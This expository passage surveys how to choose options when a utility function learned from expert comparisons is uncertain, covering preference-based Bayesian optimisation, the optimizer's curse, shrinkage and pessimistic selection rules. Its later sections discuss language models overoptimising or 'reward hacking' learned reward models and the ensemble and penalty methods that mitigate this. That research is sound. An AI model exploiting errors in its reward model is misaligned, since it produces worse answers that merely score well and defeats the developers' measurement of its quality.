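The argument for averaging the raw utilities is that the expert's answers are evidence about the size of utility differences, and rescaling discards that evidence. With the noise parameter fixed at 1, the expert should pick the better option 73% of the time when its utility is higher by 1, and 99% of the time when it is higher by 5, so the answers can support or contradict a given difference.

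Rescaling can also make the choice depend on an option that is not the best in any draw. For instance, an option C could be added to the example. In the two draws where A is better than B, C is far worse than both, so the range grows from 1 to 10. In the third draw, C lies between A and B, so the range stays the same. After rescaling, A is better by only 0.1 in each of the first two draws, but B is still better by 1 in the third, so the choice switches from A to B.

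The argument for rescaling is that comparisons determine utilities only relative to the noise in the expert's choices, so a lead of 5 may reflect a very consistent expert rather than a strong preference. Suppose the two draws that favour A describe a hasty expert and the third describes a careful one. The preference for B should not count five times as much just because the expert in that draw is more careful.

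The answers also do little to limit the scale of a draw that fits them all. If a draw puts the preferred outcome ahead by 5 in each of ten comparisons, the probability of all ten answers is 0.94. A draw with leads of 10 raises that probability to almost 1, but it counts twice as much in the raw average. The scale therefore comes mainly from the prior, and Ignatenko and colleagues advise care in setting priors for it.

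The networks in the ensemble from *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* share no common unit, so some rescaling is unavoidable. The researchers divide each network's utilities by their standard deviation over the compared outcomes. Khan and colleagues fit the weights without restriction, because the logistic formula depends on their size, and then rescale them to sum to one, on the grounds that rankings do not depend on scale. Rescaling leaves the ranking from each draw unchanged, but it can change the ranking from the average. For example, if two equally probable draws have weights (4, 1) and (0.2, 0.8), their raw average puts 70% of the weight on the first outcome, whereas the average of the rescaled weights puts 50% on it. The equivalence for linear utilities holds with either average.

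A better solution is to express every draw in a unit that has the same value whichever draw is correct. If the expert has also compared designs at different prices, the analyst can express all utilities in euros, provided the expert values a euro equally under every draw. The saturation example already has a common unit, because each unit of y lowers utility by c and the full benefit is 1 under both values of d. Rescaling the two utility functions to an equal range would remove this common unit and change the chosen y at c = 0.7 from 0.4 to 0.8.

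Without such a unit, the raw average is easier to defend if the analyst has measured the noise well by repeating questions. Otherwise, the analyst can compute both averages. If the best option differs between them, the existing comparisons are not enough to decide, and the analyst should ask the expert to compare those two options directly.

### Choosing the next trial

So far the optimiser has had to make one final choice. If it can instead test several designs and let the expert pick from the results, uncertainty affects which designs it should test, even when utility is linear.

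Suppose the utility of an outcome (a, b) is w a + (1 − w) b, where w is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. The available outcomes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and the compromise (0.55, 0.55). Their mean utilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.55, so the compromise is the best single choice. But if the expert can choose between two finished designs, the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives a utility of 0.8 for either value of w, while a pair that includes the compromise gives only 0.675 on average. The uncertainty in w changes the choice here because the expert takes the better design of the pair, and the larger of two utilities is not a linear function of w.

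Astudillo and Frazier use this in Bayesian optimisation, a method for problems in which each trial is expensive. A statistical model of the results so far predicts how useful each possible next trial would be, and the program runs the most useful one. Their rule, expected improvement under utility uncertainty, scores a possible design x by

E[max(0, U(f(x); θ) − best utility so far under θ)]

where θ stands for the parameters of the utility function. To compute the score, a program draws a utility function from the posterior and a possible test result for x. It then finds how far the utility of this result exceeds that of the best design already tested, judged by the same utility function, and counts a shortfall as zero. The score is the average over many such draws. A design can score well because it would suit one plausible kind of expert very well, even if its mean utility is mediocre.

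For linear utilities, the program can calculate the expected improvement for each θ with a formula instead of drawing test results. Let Δ be the expected lead of x over the best tested design, and σ the standard deviation of that lead. The expected improvement is then ΔΦ(Δ/σ) + σφ(Δ/σ), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative distribution. The program still has to average this over the whole posterior of θ rather than use only the mean of θ.

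Astudillo and Frazier tested this rule on five problems, with 50 to 100 runs of each. They also tested Thompson sampling, which draws one utility function and one version of f and runs the trial that is best under both. Before each trial, a simulated expert compared one random pair of earlier results without error. Both rules clearly beat random trials and ParEGO, a method that searches for the Pareto front without using preferences. Expected improvement did better than Thompson sampling on four of the five problems.

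Learning the expert's preferences helped on every problem except the placement of three ambulance bases. In that problem, the unknown weights described how much the expert valued response times in five intervals. A small region of designs had high utility for a wide range of weights, so knowing the weights more precisely made little difference.

These tests don't show how much averaging improves on a point estimate, because no method in the comparison used one. The conditions were also favourable, since the true utility function in each run came from the prior the program used.

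Among these studies, the work on monotonic networks comes closest to testing that question. It uses a version of the rule that Lin and colleagues extended to noisy measurements and batches of trials, with eight networks serving as the draws of the utility function. Each run began with 16 or 32 tested designs and 10 or 20 comparisons, then alternated single trials with single questions. Over 20 runs per problem, the ensemble found better designs than a single network, which amounts to a point estimate. But averaging eight networks also reduces overfitting, which the researchers say is likely part of the explanation, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from carrying the uncertainty to the decision.

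### What another question is worth

If the expert is still available, the analyst can also use the posterior to decide whether to ask another question. Chajewska and Koller propose the value of information for this purpose. For a question that compares outcomes A and B, Lin and colleagues write it as

V(A, B) = E[max_y E[g(y) | answer]] − max_y E[g(y)]

The first term is the mean utility of the best option after the expert answers, averaged over the possible answers. The last term is the mean utility of the best option now. V cannot be negative, because the optimiser can always keep its present choice. The question is worth asking if V exceeds the cost of the expert's time, which the analyst must express in the same unit as the utility.

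In the saturation example with c = 0.5, the best setting is y = 0.8, with a mean utility of 0.6. If the expert is asked to compare the designs with y = 0.4 and y = 0.8 and makes no mistakes, they prefer 0.4 when d is 0.4 and 0.8 when d is 0.8. The optimiser then gets a utility of 0.8 or 0.6, so asking the question raises the mean utility by 0.1, to 0.7. The gain falls to 0.05 if the expert errs 20% of the time, and to zero at an error rate of 40%. At 40%, the answer still changes the probabilities of the two values of d, but not by enough to make another setting better than 0.8.

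An analyst can therefore learn something about the utility function from a question that has no value for the decision. Ignatenko and colleagues choose the pair whose answer is expected to remove the most uncertainty about the user's responses. This suits an analyst who wants to predict the user, but some of the questions may be about differences that don't affect which option is best.

Computing V exactly takes a lot of work because every possible question requires a new posterior and a new search for each answer. Lin and colleagues replace it with the expected utility of the better outcome in the pair, E[max(g(A), g(B))], which they call EUBO. They prove that if the expert makes no errors, a pair that maximises EUBO also maximises V.

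After an error-free answer, the optimiser can at least take the outcome that the expert preferred, so its mean utility is no lower than EUBO. Conversely, for any question, there is an option that the optimiser would choose after each of the two answers. Asking the expert to compare these two options gives an EUBO at least as high as the mean utility that the original question led to. The two quantities therefore have the same maximum.

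When answers are noisy, the pair with the highest EUBO is worth at most 0.43λ less than the best error-free question, where λ is the noise parameter. This guarantee is weak when λ is large. If the best error-free question is worth 0.25, for example, the pair is not guaranteed to have any value once λ exceeds 0.58.

For a normal posterior, EUBO has a closed formula:

μ_AΦ(α) + μ_BΦ(−α) + sφ(α), with α = (μ_A − μ_B) / s

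Here μ_A and μ_B are the mean utilities and s is the standard deviation of their difference. Suppose A has a mean of 1. Pairing it with an outcome whose mean is 0.95 gives an EUBO of 1.06 if s is 0.2. Pairing it with a less familiar outcome whose mean is only 0.8 gives 1.31 if s is 1. The rule therefore favours outcomes that look good or that might turn out to be good.

Lin and colleagues also restrict the questions to outcomes that some design could probably achieve. A detector that never presses hard and never gives a false alarm would win every comparison, but no engineer can build it. Before each question, their program draws one version of f from its model and looks for the best pair among the outcomes that this version can produce. When they allowed any combination within the plausible range of each outcome, the program asked too many questions about impossible outcomes and chose worse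 designs.

The simulated experts picked the worse outcome 10% of the time. In one test, with 30 runs per problem, the program alternated three sets of 25 questions with batches of trials. The two versions of EUBO that asked about achievable outcomes consistently found better designs than every other method except an optimiser that knew the true utility function. In a separate test with a single set of questions, a rule that chose the questions whose answers were expected to be most informative about the utility function did slightly worse. Asking all 75 questions after the first batch of trials gave results statistically indistinguishable from asking them in three sets, which is useful when an expert is available for only one session.

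Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, calculate V without assuming error-free answers. They observe that the answer "A is better" is the same event as g(A) − g(B) plus a normal error being positive. If the error has a variance of 1, this answer changes the mean utility of any option y by

[φ(τ) / Φ(τ)] × Cov(g(y), g(A) − g(B)) / √(Var(g(A) − g(B)) + 1)

where τ is the expected lead of A divided by the same square root. For example, if the expected lead is 0, its variance is 3 and its covariance with g(y) is 2, the mean utility of y rises by 0.80. Options that resemble A more than B gain, and options that resemble B more lose. The formula is exact for a normal posterior, but the posterior is itself an approximation.

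They tested the rule on six standard functions with two to seven settings. In each of 20 runs per function, a simulated expert compared designs directly, answering 100 questions after an initial set. When 10% of the comparisons among the best designs were wrong, the exact rule did better on all but one function than EUBO, random questions and a rule meant for numerical measurements. At an error rate of 30%, it also did better than nearly all the alternatives. The rule for numerical measurements was competitive too, so the choice of rule may matter less than the theory suggests.

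In a separate example with error-free answers, EUBO ended slightly closer to the optimum than the exact rule, with a utility gap of 0.0182 against 0.0191. The exact rule's noise parameter was still set to 1, which implied that answers would be unreliable, so the rule avoided comparing similar designs. Wu and Gardner blame the mismatch between assumed and actual noise for its slightly worse result. An analyst who overestimates the expert's errors will therefore undervalue the close comparisons needed at the end of a search.

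## Why optimisation favours overestimated options, and how pessimism responds

After the last question, the optimiser picks the option with the highest estimated utility. That estimate is too high on average, even if each option's estimate is right on average. An option can come first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and choosing the highest estimate favours both. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect, which leaves decision-makers who take the winning estimate at face value disappointed on average.

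### The size of the overestimate

Suppose all the pinch detectors under consideration are equally good, with a true utility of 0. Their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The winner's estimate is then simply the largest of the errors, and its average grows with the number of options:

| Number of options | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of the winner | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 2.51 |

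The figures for up to ten options are Smith and Winkler's, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The same calculation gives the figure for 100 options. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, all the figures double.

The overestimate is smaller when one option is clearly better than the rest, because that option usually has the highest estimate despite the errors. With three options whose true utilities are −1, 0 and 1, the best one has the highest estimate 73% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.54. If the gaps are 2 instead of 1, the average overestimate falls to 0.21. The original paper gave much smaller figures for such cases (0.22 for a gap of 1) because of a mistake in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected.

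Ben-Haim gives a short proof that the average overestimate is never negative. Let g be the true utility and ĝ its estimate, which is right on average for each option. Let ŷ be the option with the highest estimate and y* the option that is truly best. Then

ĝ(ŷ) − g(ŷ) ≥ ĝ(ŷ) − g(y*) ≥ ĝ(y*) − g(y*)

The first step holds because no option is truly better than y*, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than ŷ. The last expression averages zero, so the winner's overestimate averages zero or more. The proof does not require normal or independent errors.

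Errors that all the options share do not affect which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. The chosen option's estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50% of the time if both errors are always the same, in which case its average error is zero.

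Errors in a learned utility function lie between these extremes. Similar designs have similar errors, so a search through a million settings doesn't involve a million independent errors. Suppose the utility is a weighted sum of two features, and the estimated weights have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the squares of each option's features sum to 1, the error in each option's estimated utility also has a standard deviation of 1. When all the options are equally good, the one with the highest estimate is overestimated by at most 1.25 on average, however many options there are. With nine features, the limit is 2.92. A neural network's errors can vary in many more ways, so a longer search can keep finding larger errors.

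### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior. If the true utilities have a normal prior with mean m and variance τ², and an estimate v has an error variance of s², the posterior mean is

m + (v − m) × τ² / (τ² + s²)

This moves every estimate towards m, and moves unreliable estimates furthest. For example, suppose the prior is standard normal, option A has an estimate of 3.0 with an error variance of 4, and option B has an estimate of 2.0 with an error variance of 0.25. Shrinking multiplies A's estimate by 1/5, giving 0.6, and B's by 1/1.25, giving 1.6, so B is the better choice even though A's original estimate was higher.

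The posterior mean of each option is its average true utility given all the estimates. The optimiser chooses using those same estimates, so its choice of B adds no information about B, and the expected disappointment is zero.

The mean utility in the previous section, E[g(p, y)], is a posterior mean of this kind. It already corrects for the curse, so shrinking the result again would correct twice. A maximum-likelihood fit does not include this correction.

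The correction depends on the prior and the error variances being right, and Ben-Haim asks where an analyst should get them. In the example, if options of this type have an average utility of 2 instead of 0, A's posterior mean is 2.2 and B's is 2.0, so A is the better choice. If the mean of 0 is right but the true utilities have a variance of only 0.25, the correct posterior means are 0.18 for A and 1.0 for B. An analyst who assumed a variance of 1 still picks B but overestimates its expected utility by 0.6.

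Analysts often estimate the prior from past options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical analysis, in which the prior itself has unknown parameters. Internet companies have thousands of past experiments, but Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian analysis is arguably especially sensitive to the prior when the analyst looks only at selected results. In a later version, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) adjust the shrinkage separately for each experiment to limit the damage from a wrong prior. They report less bias and more accurate intervals than existing methods, both in simulations and on data from Meta. An engineer with thirty past designs has much less information about the prior than an internet company does, and the optimiser may also search among designs unlike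 any of the thirty.

Shrinkage doesn't always change which option is chosen. If all the options have the same prior mean and error variance, it reduces the winner's estimate but doesn't change the ranking. *Valuing Winners* (2026) therefore distinguishes between correcting an inflated estimate and reducing regret, the loss from not choosing the best option, and argues that the best method depends on which the decision-maker wants.

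### Rules that guard against the worst case

If the analyst trusts the posterior, maximising mean utility is the right rule for someone who is neutral about risk. Suppose option A has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while option B has a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 1. Choosing A because it is less uncertain gives up 0.3 in expected utility. The benefit of pessimism has to outweigh that loss, either because the posterior may be wrong or because a bad choice would do unusual harm.

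Four rules put pessimism into practice:

| Rule | What the optimiser looks for | Why an analyst might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence bound | Highest mean minus λ standard deviations | The true utility is probably above the bound |
| Ensemble minimum | Highest value of the lowest score from any member | One member that recognises a bad option is enough to reject it |
| Minimax regret | Smallest possible loss compared with the best option | The loss has a limit, whichever remaining utility function is right |
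| Preference-robust optimisation | Highest value of the lowest expected utility under any function that fits the answers | The expected utility has a guaranteed minimum when outcomes are also uncertain |

With λ = 1, the lower bounds of A and B are 0.8 and 0.3, so the first rule picks A.

The ensemble minimum and minimax regret can favour different options. Suppose two utility functions fit the expert's answers. Option C has a utility of 1 under both, while option D has 10 under one and 0 under the other. The ensemble minimum favours C, because its lowest utility is 1 rather than 0. But choosing C could lose 9 compared with D, whereas choosing D could lose at most 1, so minimax regret favours D. An interactive system can also use minimax regret to stop asking questions once the largest possible loss is small enough. That limit on the loss is no longer guaranteed if a wrong answer has removed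 the true utility function from the set, the danger Escamocher and colleagues warn about.

Preference-robust optimisation can recommend a gamble over a certain profit. Suppose a manufacturer must choose between a certain profit of 45 million and an even chance of 0 or 100 million. The analyst gives 0 a utility of 0 and 100 million a utility of 1, and assumes that each further million adds no more utility than the one before. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.5 under every possible function. The certain profit has a utility of at least 0.45, its value if the function is a straight line. The method picks the gamble because its lowest possible expected utility is higher, even though most strongly curved functions favour the certain profit. If the manufacturer then says they prefer a certain 40 million to the gamble, the analyst can discard the straight line, and the method switches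 to the certain 45 million.

Rules that compare utilities across several functions also need a common zero, which expert comparisons alone do not provide. Without one, shifting the zero of a single ensemble member can change which option has the highest minimum utility. Regret doesn't have this problem, because it uses only differences within a single function. For the other rules, the analyst can measure every utility relative to the same reference option, such as the design now in production.

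*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) addresses this problem for language models. Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In place of a utility, it scores each answer by the logarithm of the factor by which the answer's probability has changed during training. The paper's method trains several such models. From each model's score for an answer, it subtracts that model's average score over some of the recorded answers to the same prompt, then takes the lowest result.

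### What pessimism can guarantee

A lower bound limits the loss from a bad choice even if the analyst knows little about most of the options. Suppose every estimate ĝ(y) is within b(y) of the true utility g(y), and the optimiser picks the option ŷ with the highest ĝ(y) − b(y). Then

g(ŷ) ≥ ĝ(ŷ) − b(ŷ) ≥ ĝ(y*) − b(y*) ≥ g(y*) − 2b(y*)

The loss is at most 2b(y*), a bound that depends only on how well the record covers the best option. If the optimiser maximises ĝ alone, the loss can be as large as b(y*) + b(ŷ), and ŷ is often an option with a large error.

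Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) studied this difference for linear utility functions learned from comparisons. They showed that maximum likelihood can estimate the function well over the recorded data and still lead to a bad choice. A pessimistic version of the same estimate leads to a better choice, provided the data cover the good options.

For example, suppose design A has beaten the current design in 80 of 100 comparisons. Its estimated advantage under the Bradley-Terry model is log(80/20), or 1.39. Twenty other designs are actually only as good as the current one, and the expert has compared each of them with it four times. Each has a 1 in 16 chance of winning all four by luck, which would make its maximum-likelihood utility infinite. The chance that this happens to at least one of the twenty is 72%, and a thousand more comparisons of design A would not reduce it.

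Choosing by a lower bound avoids the mistake. After four wins out of four, an analyst can be 95% confident only that the design wins at least 47% of the time, which puts its advantage at −0.11 or more. The same bound for design A is about 0.98. With this many designs the analyst would need stricter bounds, but would still choose A.

Averaging over a posterior also picks A here. With a standard normal prior for each design's advantage, the posterior mean is about 1.3 for A and about 1.1 for a design with four wins. The lower bound needs no such prior, but it doesn't help if the best design is one of the twenty, because b is large for that design and A would probably still be chosen.

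In a linear utility function, coverage depends on which features vary in the record. If the two designs in each pair always have the same number of false reversals, the weight on that feature stays unknown, so b is unbounded for any design with a different number from the reference. A fully pessimistic optimiser will then choose only among designs with the same number of false reversals as the reference.

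### From the mean to the minimum

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single formula that runs from the ensemble mean to the ensemble minimum. They imagine an adversary who wants an option to look bad and can change the probabilities of its possible utilities. The analyst believes that the utility is r₁, r₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The adversary picks new probabilities q to minimise

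Σ qᵢrᵢ + β Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q departs from p. It penalises large changes, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

At the minimum, rᵢ + β log(qᵢ/pᵢ) must be the same for every i, since otherwise the adversary could gain by moving some probability from one value to another. This gives

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(−rᵢ/β) / Z, where Z = Σ pᵢ exp(−rᵢ/β)

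Putting these probabilities back into the expression cancels the terms with rᵢ and leaves −β log Z. The pessimistic score is therefore

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

When β is very large, exp(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β, and the score approaches the mean of r. When β is close to zero, the term with the lowest utility dominates Z, so the score approaches that utility. If r is normally distributed, the score is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Developers already used a rule of this form for ensembles, with a hand-tuned penalty.

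Suppose eight of ten ensemble members give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| β | Exponential formula | Mean minus variance / 2β |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |
| Close to 0 | −2.00 | No lower limit |

At β = 1 the adversary puts 93% of the probability on the two dissenting members. The variance shortcut is too mild here because it counts high and low deviations equally, while the large deviations in this ensemble are all low. At β = 0.25 the shortcut is much too severe and gives a score below every member's. Hahami and colleagues estimate the variance by dividing by nine instead of ten, which would make this score −4.49.

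They still recommend the shortcut as the default for small ensembles. With five members, the typical error in the variance alone is about 71%, so estimating the rest of the distribution's shape is unlikely to work. The exponential formula also tends to give scores that are too high in small samples, and a single low score can dominate the result when β is small. An analyst who uses the shortcut could stop its score from falling below the lowest member's.

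β already has another role in training language models. As Liu and colleagues explain, developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, so that the model cannot drift far enough to exploit the reward model's errors. This penalty is a coefficient times the KL divergence between the two models. Hahami and colleagues use the same coefficient to weight the variance penalty, so there is nothing further to tune, but they acknowledge that the two coefficients do different jobs. The value of β also depends on the scale of the utilities. If all the scores double and β stays the same, the variance penalty becomes four times as large. Hahami and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show that this choice of β works well in training.

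### Why an optimistic formula rewards uncertainty

The same paper derives a mirror image of the formula, β log E[exp(r/β)]. At β = 1, its value for the ensemble above is 1.78, which is higher than the mean.

This version assigns the event "the answer is optimal" a probability of exp(r/β), after shifting the rewards so that the highest possible reward is 0. Since the reward is uncertain, Hahami and colleagues average this probability over the reward's possible values. The exponential curve gets steeper as r rises, so a possible reward above the mean raises the average more than one equally far below the mean lowers it.

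Suppose one answer certainly has a reward of 0, while another has a reward of 2 or −2 with equal probability. With β = 1 and a highest reward of 2, the first answer's probability of being optimal is exp(−2), or 0.14. The second's is (1 + exp(−4))/2, or 0.51, which is much higher even though both answers have a mean reward of 0.

Hahami and colleagues derive this formula by Bayesian reasoning, but its optimism comes from the link they assume between reward and the probability of being optimal. Bayesian reasoning alone does not require optimism, because the developer's usual objective is linear in the reward, so averaging it over the posterior is the same as using the mean reward.

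A bonus for uncertainty makes sense when choosing the next trial, because the expert sees the result and can reject it. If the developer acts on the choice without checking it, the bonus only adds to the optimizer's curse.

### Errors that all the members share

Developers of language models call the curse overoptimisation or reward hacking when the optimiser exploits a reward model. Hahami and colleagues summarise the early experiments. Gao and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on one reward model and judged its answers with a stronger one, and the two scores diverged as training went on. Coste and colleagues (2023) reduced the problem by using the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, or by subtracting a multiple of the ensemble's variance from its mean score. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) also found that ensembles helped, but some errors remained because every model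 in the ensemble made them.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much such errors matter. If each of J members has an error variance of σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of the ensemble mean has a variance of

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

The average disagreement, measured as the variance among the members' scores, is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J if they have no other systematic differences.

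Take ten members with σ = 1, and let the optimiser choose among 100 equally good answers with independent normal errors:

| Correlation between members | Variance of the mean's error | Average disagreement | Winner's average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.86 |

When the members' errors are correlated, the overestimate more than doubles while their disagreement halves. A rule that penalises disagreement is therefore weakest when the members' errors are most alike. Averaging ten members with a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance only as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones, and adding more members cannot reduce it below 0.5.

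Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the members' scores alone. Suppose every reward model overrates long answers by 2. The scores would be the same if long answers really were better by 2. To tell the difference, a developer needs a judgement from outside the ensemble, such as the expert's opinion of the winning answers.

Even an outside judgement can mislead, because its own random errors look like an error that all the ensemble's members share. To remove this noise, one can compare the ensemble separately with two outside judgements whose errors are independent, and keep only the errors that appear in both comparisons. Afrin and Shihab consider this most credible when the two judgements come from different kinds of source, such as an exact check and a separate judge, rather than from two closely related language models.

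Another approach is to make shared errors less likely when training the reward model. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the reward from factors that cannot be negative, with a prior that pushes most of them towards zero. They intend this to suppress features such as length and style, and report that it substantially reduces overoptimisation. The prior favours having few factors but does not separate legitimate ones from illegitimate ones, so length may still remain if the people who made the comparisons consistently favoured long answers.

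### Tests on reward models in 2025 and 2026

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) begins with a simulation of three options, where the worst has a very uncertain estimate and the other two have reliable ones. The starting policy chooses each option with equal probability. Over 1,000 sets of simulated estimates, optimising without regard to uncertainty produced a policy worse than the starting one 39% of the time. Moving less towards uncertain options did so only 0.15% of the time. The researchers picked an example with very unequal uncertainties, which is the case where accounting for uncertainty helps most.

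They then tested the idea on language models. For GPT-2, they estimated the uncertainty using ten reward models trained on the same comparisons, and used another reward model for the "true" scores. For two larger models, they used other language models to generate a range of plausible scores for each answer. In each case, they trained 80 models with the uncertainty penalty and 80 without it. Average rewards varied less among the models trained with the penalty.

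Lower variation doesn't by itself mean better answers, since a model that training left unchanged would vary least. The researchers describe the method as a trade-off, because ignoring the uncertainty may give higher rewards when the estimates are accurate. Their theory also assumes that errors for different answers are independent, but a reward model that overrates one long answer will probably overrate other long answers.

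In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested pessimism in best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers to a question and a reward model picks one. They checked whether the selected answers were correct. To measure uncertainty, they trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. This network's prediction error is large when an answer is unlike those it was trained on, so they subtracted a multiple of the error from the reward.

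The language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The second network was trained only on answers to training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and not on the other two benchmarks. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, in percent.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
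| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

With the reward model alone, a longer search eventually made the answers worse on every benchmark, and the penalty reduced this decline. On GSM8K, a version of the penalty based on a network with random features worked much worse, so it matters which features the second network has to reproduce.

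On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, however, the researchers got the best results by ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer, so the gain there can't have come from correcting the reward model's estimates. This result suggests that typical answers were more often right and that using the reward model mostly led to worse choices. The same penalty could make results worse in a task where the best answers are unusual. The main results also come from only one small language model and one reward model.

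### Searching less, and losing good unfamiliar options

A developer can also limit overoptimisation by stopping the search early. In the GSM8K results at N = 512, combining the reward model with the penalty is 9.6 percentage points better than using the reward model alone. If the developer could choose the best N for each method, the gap would shrink to 3.3 points. Finding the best N requires some questions with known answers or some direct expert judgements.

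Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, give theoretical support for this simpler approach. They measure success by win rate, which is how often the chosen answer is better than an ordinary one. They show that if the reward model usually ranks pairs of ordinary answers correctly, best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the best possible performance without any pessimism. If N is too large, it can still select answers that the reward model overrates, so they also propose a version with a penalty and prove that its performance does not decline as N grows.

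Earlier work by Huang and colleagues found plain best-of-N suboptimal, but it measured the average true reward and assumed that the reward model's numerical errors were small, so the two results don't contradict each other. A win rate counts a slight improvement as much as a large one, so it suits a developer who has only comparisons. An engineer who cares about how much force a pinch detector exerts also needs to know the size of the improvement.

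Huang and colleagues' method keeps the chosen answers statistically close to the ones the model usually gives. Yu and colleagues also object that this penalises all unusual answers, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them, and so rejects some that are slightly unfamiliar but better. Their own penalty depends on the individual answer, but it still lowers the score of a good answer that looks unlike the training examples.

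This is a serious drawback when the expert is available to assess new designs. Suppose the current pinch detector has a known utility of 1, while one with a new type of sensor has a mean utility of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1. With λ = 1, the new detector's lower bound is −0.2, so the optimiser rejects it, even though the EUBO rule from the previous section would favour comparing the two. The engineer should therefore use a pessimistic rule to decide which detector goes into production without further checks, but not which designs to test. If the engineering department tests and records only the designs that a pessimistic rule selects, it will never have data on whether the new sensor is better.

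## How biased samples of comparisons distort the learned utility

If a department files only its successful designs, the expert can compare only good designs. How much this distorts the learned utility function depends on how the comparisons were selected and on whether the analyst's family of utility functions contains the true one. Sometimes the analyst just needs more comparisons. In other cases, adding more comparisons of the same kind leaves the estimate wrong and makes it look more certain.

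### What can be selected

Selection can affect a record of comparisons in four ways:

- The department keeps some outcomes and discards others, such as failed pinch detectors.
- The expert compares some pairs more often than others. A department may compare each new design with the one in production, but hardly ever compare two new designs with each other.
- Some answers go missing, because the expert skips a question or the analyst removes ties.
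- Only some of the people whose preferences matter give answers.

Records of everyday behaviour often combine several of these. Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026) study purchases at an online wine shop in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*. They count a customer who bought one category of wine and not another as preferring the first. They point out that customers can only compare wines they have come across, and that ignoring this confuses exposure with taste. Suppose customers like two wines equally, and 30% of those who see either wine buy it, but 90% see wine A and only 10% see wine B. Then 27% of customers buy A and 3% buy B. If the purchases are independent, 26.2% buy only A and 2.2% buy only B, so A appears to win 92% of the comparisons, even though most of the customers who bought only A never saw B.

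Missing answers do not bias the learned utility if an answer is equally likely to go missing whichever design it favours. Suppose an expert prefers A to B 62% of the time. The log-odds (the logarithm of A's wins divided by its losses) are then 0.5, which is the difference in utility under the Bradley-Terry model. If the department loses half of all the answers, A still wins 62% of the rest. But if it loses half of the answers that favour B and none of the others, A wins 77% of the rest and the log-odds rise to 1.19. The error is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of keeping an answer that favours A and the chance of keeping one that favours B, here log 2, so it does not shrink as the record grows.

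It is less clear how to handle ties. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analysed 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots, and excluded the 31% that were ties. If A wins 40 comparisons, B wins 20 and 40 are ties, dropping the ties gives log-odds of 0.69 in A's favour, while counting each tie as half a win for each gives 0.41. A ranks above B under both rules, but some pairs tie more often than others, so the choice of rule changes some utility differences more than others. This can matter when the optimiser trades one quality against another.

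### When selection costs only precision

An unrepresentative set of pairs does not bias the estimate in a large record if the family contains the expert's true utility function and selection depends only on quantities in the model, such as force and false reversals.

To see why, take a single pair. Let q be the probability that the expert prefers A, and m the same probability under a candidate utility function. The average log-likelihood of an answer is

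q log m + (1 − q) log(1 − m)

This is highest when m = q. The true utility function gives m = q for every pair, so no other function does better on any pair, or in total, however often each pair occurs. Tian (2024) gives this argument for likelihood models in general in *Lecture 3*, and credits the first analysis to Shimodaira's paper *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Weighting the log-likelihood is the usual remedy when the family is wrong.

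Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the same for the Bradley-Terry model. If some utility function matches the true probabilities, the best fit to unlimited data reproduces them for the pairs that occur in the data. For any other pair, the prediction depends on how the family of utility functions extrapolates beyond the data.

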